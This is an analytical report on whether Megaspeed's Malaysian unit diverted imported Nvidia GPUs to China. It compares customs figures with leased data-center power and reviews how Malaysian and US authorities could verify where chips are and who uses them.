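Megaspeed was the Singapore business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company that split it off in 2023. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imports servers and installs them in leased data halls. In December 2025, Bloomberg estimated from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that Megaspeed's imports since its founding were worth at least $4.6 billion. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), that sum bought about 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwell chips.

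The value and the count are roughly consistent. Together they imply an average of $34,000 per chip. Later reports of Megaspeed's orders imply about $30,000 for each H100 or H200 and $45,000 for each Blackwell chip. If half the chips were Blackwells, the total at those prices would be $5.1 billion, which is compatible with a minimum of $4.6 billion.

At 1.5 kilowatts each, 136,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts. At 2.1 kilowatts each, the upper figure for a chip in one of Nvidia's large racks, they would need about 290 megawatts. An even mix of older and Blackwell chips would need around 240 megawatts, more than a sixth of what all Malaysian data centers drew in August 2026.

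Nvidia staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs when they visited Megaspeed's data centers, according to inventory details that Bloomberg said US officials had received. Megaspeed had imported more than 68,000, so over 60,000 were not in the halls Nvidia checked. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reports that Nvidia also inspected warehouses and said the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the boxes in the warehouses matched the missing number.

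Nvidia's public statements became slightly more cautious. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again. Nvidia gave no percentage, but if it had identified 95%, about 6,800 chips would still be unaccounted for.

### Where the chips could have run

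Reports published in 2026 give enough detail to add up the capacity of most of Megaspeed's leases. The largest known site in 2025 was at Bridge Data Centres, an operator owned by the US investment firm Bain Capital. Bridge had earmarked 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer*. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that Speedmatrix also leased 18 megawatts from DayOne.

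Information about other sites comes from 110 internal records of contract approvals in 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists an agreement with YTL for 96 megawatts over seven years, a proposed 100-megawatt deal with Computility Technology, and leases with a stated value but no stated size.

YTL was charging $897 million, or about $1.3 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, a $53 million lease with Brightray Science would buy about 8 megawatts for five years. A $66 million lease with GDS, DayOne's former parent, is probably the DayOne lease under an older name, so including both would count the same hall twice.

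| Site | IT power (megawatts) | What is known about its timing |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, Malaysia | 68.4 | In use in autumn 2025, given to another tenant by February 2026 |
| DayOne, Malaysia | 18 | Leased, start date unknown, DayOne ending the contract since November 2026 |
| Brightray, Malaysia | About 8, from the rent | Unknown |
| YTL, Johor | 96 | Agreement recorded in May 2025, delivery date unknown |
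| Computility, Malaysia | 100 | Proposed, for delivery in two phases during 2026 |
| MSFusion, Johor | About 210, from the grid allocation | Planned |

The first three sites total about 94 megawatts, enough for 45,000 to 63,000 chips depending on the type. If those sites were all Megaspeed had in November 2025, it was short by 105 to 195 megawatts, and more than half of its imports could not have been running. Adding all the YTL capacity brings the total to 190 megawatts and reduces the shortage to between 10 and 100 megawatts.

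So the result depends heavily on whether YTL's halls were ready. They probably weren't fully ready, because Bloomberg described Bridge as Megaspeed's largest site "by far" that autumn, and YTL, at 96 megawatts, would have been larger. Some chips did reach YTL at some point, since the New York Times reported that, according to Tan, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. YTL had converted 80 megawatts at Kulai to colocation by mid-2025, which may have made room for this tenant, but that is a guess based on the dates.

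### The unfinished campus at Kota Tinggi

MSFusion, another Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia, agreed in August 2025 to buy about 21 hectares in Kota Tinggi, Johor, for RM263.2 million. The seller said TNB had already allocated 300 megawatts to the land, according to w.media's *MSFusion buys US$62.3 million Johor land for data center* (2025). At a peak PUE of 1.4, that would leave about 210 megawatts for IT equipment, nearly enough for all 136,000 chips.

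Adding this campus to the total would be a mistake. The purchase depended on approval for a data center, and Data Center Map's *MSFusion Sdn Bhd* still lists the site as planned. It also describes the project as contingent on MSFusion securing the 300 megawatts, which suggests that the seller's allocation might not pass automatically to the buyer.

The land came with a water allocation of 1.06 million liters a day, which gives a rough idea of what the company planned. Running 210 megawatts of computers on that much water would require a WUE of about 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, at the upper end of Bernama's range for liquid cooling. At Johor's permitted maximum of 1.8, the same water would support only about 25 megawatts. Data Center Map says that Megaspeed was planning liquid-cooled sites, so the figures fit a campus for dense AI racks. They don't help locate chips that arrived before the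 campus existed.

### Why Megaspeed may have bought chips before it had the power

If Megaspeed had been stockpiling chips, one would expect a shortage of power to run them in late 2025. It made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to start requiring permits for chip exports to Southeast Asia. A buyer facing that deadline would order chips before finding data-center space for them. The rule never took effect, but Megaspeed had already placed its orders.

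The leases fit this explanation. Megaspeed's records show the YTL agreement in May 2025, which required a $300 million bank guarantee, and the Computility proposal in August, the month of the Kota Tinggi purchase. A company that had already sent its chips to China would have had much less reason to commit to nearly 200 megawatts of space for them. This is probably the best public evidence that Megaspeed meant to run most of its chips in Malaysia, though it doesn't rule out that some were diverted, and part of the new space was presumably for later orders.

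But most of the Blackwell chips had been in the region for more than six months when Bloomberg published its findings, while Epoch AI usually allows three months between sale and use. At $45,000 each, 60,000 of these chips cost about $2.7 billion, and they lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so leaving them in boxes is expensive.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, re-export or transship high-performance US AI chips, but it requires none to import them (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed*). Many of the Blackwell chips arrived before July, so for some weeks a shipper would not have needed a Malaysian permit to move them out, although sending them to China would still have required a US license. The lack of a Malaysian permit therefore can't show that the chips stayed.

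### What is missing from the sum

The import figure could be too low because it covers only Malaysia and Indonesia, leaving out chips shipped directly to other countries. For example, Megaspeed's Thai unit bought parts for 85 racks of Blackwell servers due for installation in Bangkok in April 2025. Those racks would need about 12 megawatts. The table excludes the Bangkok hall because its chips are probably not in the customs count.

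Sources also disagree about the period the $4.6 billion covers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through trade and company records, gives it as the total for 2022 to 2025. Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, gives it for Speedmatrix alone from December 2024 to January 2026, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*. The New York Times found that Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of Nvidia products in three months from mid-2024, in an investigation reprinted in ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). If Culper's dates are right, the $4.6 billion excludes those purchases, which would add roughly 30,000 chips and 45 megawatts of power demand.

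Megaspeed also had sites in Indonesia whose power capacity is not public. Its records include a project there with 625 systems, worth about $340 million. If each system was an eight-chip Blackwell server, the project would need about 10 megawatts.

Lease reports don't always specify whether their figures cover IT power or power for the whole facility. If all 190 megawatts in Malaysia were facility power, only about 136 would be available for computers, and the shortage would grow by more than 50. Chips may also draw less than their rated power. At 80% of that rating, the middle estimate of demand would fall from 240 megawatts to 192, almost exactly the capacity with YTL included.

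Each of these errors could be tens of megawatts, and some would increase the estimated power shortage while others would reduce it. With YTL's halls fully available, the shortage is too small to be sure it exists. Without them, a middle estimate is about 145 megawatts, and correcting any one of these errors would still leave a shortage. Bloomberg was therefore very likely right that Megaspeed had imported far more chips than it was running in late 2025, but the evidence doesn't show whether that was still true a year later.

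### The servers that left Bridge

In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that Zenlayer, a cloud company based in Los Angeles, had taken all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed, enough for about 45,000 H100s or H200s. Bridge gave no reason for the change. This made it harder to compare the imported chips with the power available to run them, because Nvidia had seen large numbers of servers at the site the previous autumn.

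Zenlayer could have taken over the machines along with the space, or Megaspeed could have moved them to YTL or put them in storage. Bloomberg raised the question of what would happen to them, but Nvidia would not say whether it had gone back to check, and Bridge, Bain and Zenlayer declined to comment. Assuming YTL had delivered everything, the loss of Bridge reduced Megaspeed's known capacity in Malaysia to about 120 megawatts, half of what 136,000 chips would need.

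Culper offered a more serious explanation, citing one unnamed source who said Bridge had caught Megaspeed using the site for "dummy servers" while diverting the real ones. Nobody has confirmed this, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Culper's financial interest calls for extra caution. Meter readings held by the operator and TNB would make the claim easy to test, because a hall full of working chips in 2025 would have drawn tens of megawatts more than one full of dummy servers.

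### What Alibaba was paying for

The internal records are much better evidence about rental. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, is one of the main customers in them. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, close to the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the entries are separate, they cover 1,055 racks, or about 76,000 chips, which would need 144 to 159 megawatts.

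That is a little more than the minimum number of Blackwell chips in the customs data, and the deposits came just before Megaspeed's six weeks of heavy buying, so Alibaba's money may have paid for most of the Blackwell imports. The entries could also overlap, since both amend the same agreement and Reuters warns that its $13.3 billion total includes amendments and overlapping transactions.

Two smaller contracts match the quantities in Megaspeed's purchases exactly. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres for $547 million, and a $445 million agreement with Apex covers 2,248 "computing modules". In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules for $804 million. Another Apex agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second), due for delivery by the end of February 2026. Nvidia rates a 72-chip GB300 rack at 180 petaflops on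 16-bit numbers, without sparsity, so 249 racks would provide 44,820 petaflops.

Those numbers are unlikely to match by chance, which suggests that Speedmatrix bought about 36,000 chips specifically to fill Alibaba's orders. In the dispute over the older US rules, it is easier to argue that a supplier exported chips "for" a Chinese company when the middleman ordered exactly what that company had contracted to use.

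Speedmatrix had also pledged equipment to Apex as security in June 2024, and the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). A customer that pays billions in advance has an ordinary reason to ask for such security, and the pledge doesn't show where the equipment is.

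None of this is evidence that chips went to China. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) says the documents don't show any hardware arriving there or name the end users. Contracts for computing capacity through March 2028 suggest that Alibaba expected to use the chips remotely. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, so the purchases can't simply be added to the customs count.

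### Blackwell chips in Shanghai

Loan documents provided evidence of Blackwell chips in China. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged equipment including a GB300 rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan (about $14 million). The rack was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed money in late 2025, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

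Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required a US license. Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built it. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, adds that Gigabyte wouldn't name the first buyer and that the route to Shanghai is unclear. Shuoyao called its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

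The finding makes diversion through some channel more likely, but it doesn't connect the rack to Megaspeed's imports. Culper says most of Speedmatrix's imports came from Aivres, but that Gigabyte's server business also sold to Speedmatrix and to a company Culper believes is related. Gigabyte has many other customers. Gigabyte sales records matching the serial number to a delivery in Malaysia would be far stronger evidence than any power calculation.

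The hardware described in the reports is also much smaller than the gap in Malaysia. One GB300 rack holds 72 chips, and Kezhan listed 32 servers with H200s, which would hold another 256. Together, these chips need about half a megawatt, or 0.2% of the power for Megaspeed's imports. The collateral may have included more hardware, since a rack like this costs $3 million to $4 million, much less than the $14 million loan. Still, a diversion of this size would never show up in the chip-to-power test, because a 1% error in the number of imported chips would change the result several times as much.

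Customs records have revealed some small diversions. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would buy around 400 chips at Megaspeed's average price. C4ADS thinks its findings understate the true volume. It discusses Megaspeed mainly because the company's ownership is unclear, not because it traced the company's chips to China.

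### The blacklisting and the companies' replies

On 23 November 2026 the US government added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Apex and three other companies to its Entity List, a register of organizations that need a license to receive US-controlled goods. Officials will refuse these licenses by default. The rule cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't state that a diversion happened. The listing therefore adds little to the evidence on where the chips are, although officials may have unpublished intelligence.

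The US government had been investigating since 2024. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the government requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and that in June US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list. Yet Speedmatrix's order for 249 GB300 modules from Aivres is dated July 2025, and another batch of Blackwell chips arrived that November. Stopping direct sales evidently did not stop the supply, because Nvidia sells most of its chips through server makers. Nvidia now says it doesn't plan to sell to Aivres.

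Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says it has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. In December 2026, it told Reuters that it follows the export rules and is cooperating with congressional investigations.

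Malaysia's position has hardened since December 2025, when its trade ministry saw no clear evidence of violations. On 13 November 2026 the ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that its visits to their data centers were routine monitoring. It is reviewing whether anyone improperly re-exported the chips. Nobody has yet published a count matching Speedmatrix's imports to servers in halls and warehouses, so there is no proof of whether all the chips stayed in Malaysia or many left.

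This comparison will now be harder to interpret. After the listing, Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise every data-center operator in the country not to host or lease space to the seven companies, and DayOne began ending Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt contract. If other operators do the same, Megaspeed will have no power in Malaysia for any of its chips, including those that never left the country. The DayOne hall alone has room for about 9,000 to 12,000 chips, and whoever now owns them will have to move them to another site or leave them switched off.

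## How governments can check a suspicious site

Officials have records that researchers and journalists can't get, but they are spread across several agencies in three countries. Malaysia's utility knows how much power a data center draws, another Malaysian body knows who has leased space in it, and US officials may know who bought the chips. None of them can normally see who logs in to the servers.

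### Which body can see what

| Body | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the utility | Each site's contracted demand and metered load | Chip types, customers, power generated on site |
| Malaysian Investment Development Authority | Approved projects, operators and declared tenants | Companies that rent computing from a tenant |
| Malaysia's trade ministry | Applications to export US AI chips, findings from its own visits | Chips that leave without an application |
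| Companies Commission of Malaysia | Directors, shareholders and parent companies | Customers |
| Singapore Customs | Declarations for goods entering or leaving Singapore | What happens to a server after it reaches Malaysia |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | License applications, exporters' reports, sellers' records | Foreign meters, leases and data halls, unless someone cooperates |

The investment authority's tenant records have already helped to check one blacklisted company. When the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026, it listed three of them under Malaysia, Mustaffa reported. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that there were only two. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the third, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary, and that the authority's records showed it neither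 operated a data center in Malaysia nor leased space in one. But a company that rented chips from a declared tenant would probably not appear in those records.

Singapore's customs officers can compare a shipment's contents with its declaration, and its prosecutors can charge people who lie. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud under Singapore law, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. Singapore's ministers have said the country has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. If a company truthfully declares a shipment to Johor and then rents the chips to a Chinese developer, Singapore may have nothing to prosecute.

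The Bureau of Industry and Security had few records of its own on Johor until recently. Before 19 November 2026, most buyers there without a Chinese parent could receive chips without a license, so exporters didn't have to file an application naming the buyer and the intended use. Exporters now have to apply for a license, or file reports if the customer has a US parent. For chips that arrived earlier, US officials have to ask the sellers, as they did when they requested Nvidia's sales records in 2025.

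### Legal limits on US checks and electricity records

US officials need Malaysia's consent to inspect a data center there, because international law bars a government from enforcing its laws on another country's territory without that country's consent. The US Bureau of Industry and Security carries out "end-use checks" abroad, some before it grants a license and some after delivery, but its officers need the company to let them in and the host government to allow the visit. US and Singaporean officials jointly checked Megaspeed in June 2025.

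The bureau's main leverage is its control over future supply. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, it can put a company on a list of unverified buyers if the host government has blocked a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it can start moving the company to the much stricter Entity List. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar principle in nuclear inspections, where a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. A refusal is weaker evidence against a company when it comes from the government and the company had no say.

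Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act protects individuals, so it doesn't cover the electricity records of a company's data center. The supply agreement may still make those records confidential, and the operator has good reason to want them kept private, because competitors and lenders could tell from monthly readings how full the halls are. Malaysian energy officials can obtain figures from TNB for their own work, but that doesn't oblige them to share the figures with Washington.

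In a criminal case, US prosecutors could ask for the records under the mutual legal assistance treaty that the United States and Malaysia signed in 2006. Countries can often refuse such requests if the conduct would not be a crime under their own law. That could be a serious obstacle in a rental case, because no Malaysian law is known to prohibit renting chips to a Chinese developer.

It might work better for US officials to ask Malaysia a narrower question, such as whether a site drew at least 15 megawatts throughout October 2025. Malaysia could answer yes or no without handing over the power readings. The answer would be enough to test a claim that 10,000 H100s were running there, and a competitor would learn very little from it.

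### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's trade ministry introduced its permit rule in July 2025. The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* reported that the rule covers exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US chips. Transshipped goods change ships or planes in Malaysia, while goods in transit pass through on their way elsewhere.

The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that lets it control goods not on the country's list of sensitive items. It also told companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item if they know or suspect that someone will misuse it.

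The rule made moving chips out of the country without a permit a matter for Malaysian law, where before it might have violated only US law. It also gives officials a simple way to work out how many chips should still be there:

Chips that should be in Malaysia = recorded imports − permitted exports

If companies imported 50,000 chips after July 2025 and the ministry approved the export of 2,000, inspectors should be able to find 48,000. In practice the import figure is less certain, because Malaysia requires no special permit to import the chips. Officials have to rely on ordinary customs declarations, which may list a server but not the chips inside. Chips that arrived before July 2025 need a separate count.

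The rule doesn't address remote access. The Star noted that Chinese data centers in Malaysia could still import US chips for use there in some cases, although US law would require a license if the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

The ministry has not published how many servers its officials counted on their visits to Speedmatrix's data centers, or whether they compared serial numbers with import papers. The visits are therefore weak evidence about whether any chips are missing.

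### The law Malaysia was considering

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that the country was considering a law to monitor data-center operations, including their use of high-performance chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that companies planning data centers would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in. The GPU requirement would be new, since Johor's planning checklist doesn't include it.

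The reported list did not include the customers who would use the GPUs. It was also unclear whether operators of Malaysia's 55 working data centers would have to make the same disclosures as applicants for new ones. If they were exempt, the law would not cover most of the chips that worry US officials today.

Johari wanted companies to import restricted chips for domestic use and not for re-export. A chip in Johor that Alibaba uses from China has not been re-exported, so Malaysia might well count this as domestic use. The US rule may require a license for that arrangement. A law based on Johari's distinction could greatly help prevent diversion but leave remote rental unrestricted.

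Johari also said at first that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, seeing no law that would apply if the company had bought the GPUs for its own use. A week later AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Malaysia was investigating the company. Johari said the country had still received no evidence of illegal re-exports and asked for the manifests, the documents that list a shipment's cargo. "We cannot simply accuse," Johari said. Requiring evidence first is fair for a prosecution but is a high standard for an inspection, because officials often find such evidence by inspecting.

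### Arguments over closer monitoring

Malaysia has practical reasons to monitor its data centers, whatever it thinks of US policy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting trade or by downgrading their status in the US export-control system. A government with its own count of chips would be much better able to answer an accusation of tolerating evasion.

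Honest operators could benefit too. Johari expects companies with customers from outside the United States to face more extensive US checks, and an inventory that Malaysian officials had verified might make a license or a bank loan easier to get. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues more broadly that if the United States could check how buyers use exported chips, it might be able to replace some country-wide restrictions with narrower ones, and American companies could sell more.

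The cost depends heavily on the type of monitoring. Counting every chip in a large hall is slow, but inspectors can check a random sample of servers against the import papers. If a hall should contain 1,500 servers with eight chips each, and 10% of the servers don't match the papers, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mismatch. If only 1% don't match, inspectors need to check about 270 servers for a 95% chance of finding one. Either check would cost little compared with the hardware, since a single rack of recent chips costs $3 million to $4 million. Permanent sensors and resident inspectors would cost far more, and the proposal's published details don't cover who would pay for any of this.

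Sovereignty is a harder objection to answer. Malaysian ministers have long said the country recognizes only United Nations sanctions, and a law requiring local officials to report Chinese customers to Washington would be hard to reconcile with that position. Malaysia is also China's largest trading partner in Southeast Asia, The Star reported, and the two governments promised in April 2025 to cooperate more on AI and "data linkages". Malaysia would find it easier to defend a law that enforced its own export permits, even if US officials also found the results useful.

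Companies may object most to disclosing customer names, because this would help competitors and could upset the customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that badly designed verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. It suggests limiting checks to large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips running for months. The US license threshold is lower, at about 760 H100s, so monitoring based on it would cover smaller customers than the paper suggests checking.

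### What research says about power monitoring and inspections

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well different methods would detect undeclared data centers. Power monitoring means searching a utility's records for a large load that changes little between day and night. Foreign governments can take satellite images without permission, but they need the utility's cooperation to search its records.

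A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, but that doesn't show it is an AI data center. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospital campuses can look similar. So can cryptocurrency mines, and US officials have identified 137 of these with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. At about 1 megawatt, close to the US license threshold, a utility can't tell a data center from a large hotel, a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange by the size of its load. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a data center drawing 0.1 megawatts has no distinguishing power signature.

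The number of sites to screen also rises quickly as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. There is no count for 1 megawatt, but if the number of data centers falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size, roughly 1,800 to 6,300 would be above that threshold. This is only an interpolation from estimates that were probably too low for large sites even in 2023, and it leaves out the hotels and warehouses that a search would also flag.

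Malaysia has an easier task because it already knows where its large data centers are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates the problem of finding hidden sites from that of accounting for the use of known ones, and Johor mostly poses the second problem. For known sites, the paper proposes sensors to measure the power going to the AI chips. Inspectors would compare the readings with the operator's declared work. If the declared jobs should have used 7 megawatts and the chips drew 10, the operator would have to explain the other 3 megawatts.

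According to the paper, this method still needs research, partly because inspectors need a reliable way to predict how much power a job should use. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could start sooner. A technician in Johor may know which company's engineers call when a server fails, information that power meters don't record. But how well this approach works depends on how many people know the truth and how loyal they are to their employer.

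Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors and five included power monitoring, but only two required computing providers to check who their customers were. That balance makes sense for an agreement that restricts what anyone may do with the chips, but it is less helpful for a US rule under which a training run may need a license depending on who ordered it.

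Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility, and they acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems could block a method that would work technically. That seems likely in Johor, where TNB already has the readings but it is unclear who may see them. Deliberate concealment can weaken any single method, so agreement between independent records matters more than precision in one of them.

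### What the US rule requires companies to check

The November 2026 rule leaves much of the investigation to companies. Chip exporters already had to find out where a buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Now they must also consider whom the buyer will serve. The rule calls for "robust due diligence" by exporters and data centers, which must find out whether anyone in China or another listed country owns any part of a customer or controls it, even through another company.

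The ownership check is broader than the license requirement. A customer with a 20% Chinese shareholder doesn't need a license for that reason alone if its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore. The supplier still has to investigate the shareholder, because a minority shareholder may control the company, or the stake may indicate that the company has a different parent.

A supplier's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale, but the license requirement also covers later changes in who uses the chips. An operator therefore needs to keep checking its customers after they sign a contract, including how many chips each one is using and whether it resells them. Morrison Foerster also advises companies with several sites to assess whether the rule would count those sites as linked, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

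Rentals below the threshold are still largely free of these controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the rule as narrowing, but not entirely overturning, the bureau's older position on cloud computing.

The United States similarly requires buyers in China that receive H200-class chips under its January 2026 policy to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). In both cases, US officials depend on a foreign company to screen its own paying customers. A large operator that needs new chips every year has a strong reason to do this properly, while a small firm that has already received all the chips it wants has much less to lose.

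### Checking a hypothetical 100-megawatt site

Suppose US officials suspect a campus in Johor with an announced capacity of 100 megawatts. It might be unfinished, empty, or full of ordinary servers. If it has advanced AI chips, they might serve permitted customers or a Chinese developer that needs a license. Some chips might also have gone on to China. An investigator should start with the records easiest to get, since the later steps require much more cooperation.

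Satellite images show that two of the four planned halls have roofs and cooling equipment, while the other two are bare steel frames. The cooling equipment suggests about 36 megawatts of IT power, with a range of 26 to 50 megawatts based on Epoch AI's usual error. The images rule out a full 100-megawatt campus, but the two finished halls could still be empty.

**The supply contract.** TNB has agreed to supply 55 megawatts now and 100 eventually. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the finished halls need about 50 megawatts, so the operator can run them without a larger grid connection. A government can learn little from the other 45 megawatts. Even if the operator had reserved half of its power for Chinese clients, as Mustaffa's source described, that would show only that it hoped to attract them.

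The site's metered load has held steady at 28 megawatts for three months. Cooling and other overhead add a third to the computers' own use, so the computers are drawing about 21 megawatts, enough to run some 14,500 H100s at full power. The halls therefore aren't empty, but the load could come from ordinary servers, such as a Malaysian bank's, or from AI chips that a Chinese laboratory rents. If the meter had shown 3 megawatts instead, the investigator would urgently need to find out where any imported chips had gone.

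Import papers list 16,000 H100s for the site. Malaysian inspectors find 12,000 in the racks and 3,000 in sealed boxes, with serial numbers that match the papers. The installed chips need about 17 megawatts, which is consistent with the meter reading if ordinary servers use the remaining 4 or so. The inspectors can now rule out that the halls contain no AI chips, or that most of the shipment went to China.

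If inspectors can't find 1,000 of the chips, the owner could have sold them to another Malaysian company, exported them with a permit or diverted them. The trade ministry can check its permits for an export, but confirming a sale within Malaysia would require the buyer's records and a second inspection. The power readings won't help, because 1,000 H100s need only about 1.5 megawatts.

The inspectors also don't know who is using the 12,000 chips they found. An H100 has the same serial number and sits in the same rack whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou. The owner can change customers in minutes without touching the hardware, and several customers can share one server. Internet traffic might not help much either. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the data center.

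The leases list two tenants with AI chips: an American cloud company, which has 2,000, and a Singapore firm that rents out computing, which has 10,000. The Singapore firm's contracts and billing records show that 6,500 of its chips serve Japanese and Malaysian companies. The other 3,500 serve a Singapore-registered customer whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. Singapore's company registry may help trace that parent, and access logs can show whether the customer used the chips it paid for.

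These records show that the site doesn't serve only local, regional and American companies. The Hangzhou group's 3,500 H100s have a combined TPP of about 55 million, more than four times the license threshold. That doesn't prove a violation. The Singapore firm may have a license, or it may have served this customer before the rule took effect and have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The chips may also run only an exempt recommender system, which officials could confirm from the customer's software and job records but not from its invoices.

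The American company has to answer the same questions. Its 2,000 chips are more than twice the threshold, and having a US parent doesn't exempt it if it rents them to a Chinese developer.
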